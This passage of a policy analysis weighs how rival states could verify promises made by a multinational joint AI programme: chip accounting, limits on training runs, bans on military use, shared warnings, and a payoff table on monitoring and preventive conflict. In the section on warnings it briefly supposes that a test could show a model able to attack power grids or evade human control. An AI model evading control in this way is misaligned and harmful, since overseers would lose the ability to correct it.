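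Two decades would be far too long for AI, and the group also benefited from arms control institutions that already existed. Daley proposes short rounds of testing that governments could run in parallel or leave to unofficial groups at first. Chip makers, cloud companies, laboratories and independent scientists would measure what each method detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. They could start with a practice data centre that contains no real secrets. China and the United States might agree to that well before either would let inspectors into a working site.

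### What outsiders would need from a joint programme

Partners in a joint programme could check one another fairly easily. If their engineers worked in the same data centre, they would probably notice a large undeclared training run. But a rival would have little reason to trust the partners' assurances, since all of them would benefit from the programme's success. It would want evidence its own experts could examine, or a report from a body it trusted.

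Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying. Daley imagines a jointly governed technical office that would receive records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access if something looked wrong. The rival might fear that the office would overlook violations, while the partners might fear that the rival's spies would get into it. The second fear is hard to dismiss because US intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq to spy. An office staffed mainly by the partners' citizens would do little to reassure anyone else.

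Having more partners could make access harder to arrange. There could be more sites to inspect, and each partner has its own secrets. If every partner can veto an inspection, inspectors can get no more access than the most secretive partner allows. If nine governments decided independently and each had a 90 per cent chance of approving a proposed procedure, the chance that all nine would approve it would be 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. Access for inspectors, like any other promise to outsiders, should therefore be in the founding agreement.

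The rival would also want to know what the partners were doing outside the programme. An American company could carry out a training run that the joint programme had promised not to attempt. Forethought's plan would ban frontier training outside the project, but inspectors would then have to look for hidden sites throughout the members' territory.

A coalition of democracies would probably be easier to observe from outside than China is. In the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage against the more closed Soviet Union, so it wanted inspections, which Moscow resisted. A joint programme might be in the same position. China could learn a good deal about it from newspapers and company accounts, and might see little reason to open its own data centres in return.

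### Promising no training run above a limit

This would be the easiest of a joint programme's possible promises for a rival to check. Inspectors could account for the chips at declared sites, and very large undeclared sites would be difficult to hide. Daley discusses a similar arrangement in which the United States and China would each declare any large training run in advance and let the other monitor it. A joint programme would need the same evidence to show that it was keeping to a strict limit, but its members would also have to apply the limit to their national laboratories.

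If the rival believed the evidence, it would have less reason to fear a sudden lead and so less reason to attempt preventive sabotage. But it would probably continue its counter-build-up, because a fixed limit loses its value as algorithms improve and the rival would want to be ready in case the agreement collapsed.

The programme would probably have to offer more than reassurance before the rival opened its own sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that good checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some sweeping export bans. China might value access to better chips more than any promise about the programme's training runs. The United States would have to decide whether the information it gained justified strengthening a competitor.

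### Promising no military use

A promise never to use the programme's models for military purposes would be much harder to check. The great powers had this problem with aircraft between the wars. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and the British government remarked on "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to verify than limits on army vehicles alone, but the economic cost could have been too high. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the same dilemma for technology in general.

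The partners could make a narrower promise that a particular model would run only in named data centres with no military customers. Inspectors might be able to confirm what ran there, but they could not rule out an army having a copy. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules their methods might eventually verify, but those methods deal with thousands of chips working for months, and an army could run a finished model on far fewer. The commitment on human involvement in military operations that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would be hard to check for the same reason.

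A rival's military planners would therefore probably ignore the promise and continue their counter-build-up. The promise might do more to win over voters in the partner countries, who could otherwise be receptive to the rival's propaganda. That benefit might not last, because any contract between a defence ministry and a company in the programme would make it easy for the rival to allege hypocrisy.

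### Promising to share warnings of dangerous results

The partners could also promise to tell the rival if a test showed, for example, that a model could attack power grids or evade human control. Inspectors could check that a reported test had used the real model, but they couldn't prove that the partners had reported every alarming result. The two sides would have to define a dangerous result in advance, without the agreed physical standards that arms inspectors have.

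Even so, the promise could be useful without complete verification, because if both sides feared losing control of a model, each would have its own reason to pass on some warnings. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings is a weaker bargain than a limit on capability but may be easier to reach, since both sides could continue their work. An exchange would be most likely to affect a rival that was undecided between waiting and sabotage, because a credible explanation might keep it from mistaking an accident for an attack. It wouldn't give the rival much reason to stop building its own AI.

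The warning would have to come early, because a rival that learns about a dangerous model only after the partners have trained and copied it can no longer prevent anything. Daley therefore recommends monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that both sides have agreed beforehand. But the rival would also learn from an early warning how far ahead the programme was.

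### When openness reveals a lead

Daley accepts that a state expecting a lasting, decisive lead would have little incentive to join such an arrangement. The earlier worked example shows why. If the programme was certain to succeed, the rival would get 450 from conflict now and 300 from waiting. Suppose instead that the programme has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that the rival will keep the full 1,100 if it fails. Without monitoring, the rival would wait, because waiting is worth 700 on average. With perfect monitoring, it could wait if the programme was going to fail and attack if it was going to succeed.

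| | If the programme fails | If it succeeds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, without monitoring | 1,100 | 300 | 700 |
| Rival, with monitoring | 1,100 | 450 | 775 |
| Programme, without monitoring | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| Programme, with monitoring | 0 | 450 | 225 |

Monitoring would help the rival, hurt the programme, and cause a conflict that would not happen if the rival remained uninformed. Even if the programme could commit to giving the rival 35 a year after succeeding, just enough to avoid the conflict, its average would rise only to 325 and it would still prefer secrecy.

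The answer changes if the rival is already very suspicious, because it will attack without waiting for inspectors once it puts the programme's chance of success above about 81 per cent. If the true chance is 90 per cent and the rival knows this, the programme can expect a payoff of 450 if it stays secret, 405 if it accepts monitoring alone, and 585 if it combines monitoring with the binding payment. In this example, openness benefits the programme only when the rival is already close to attacking and the programme can make a concession that the rival trusts. By then, the two sides might have very little time to negotiate the monitoring or the concession.
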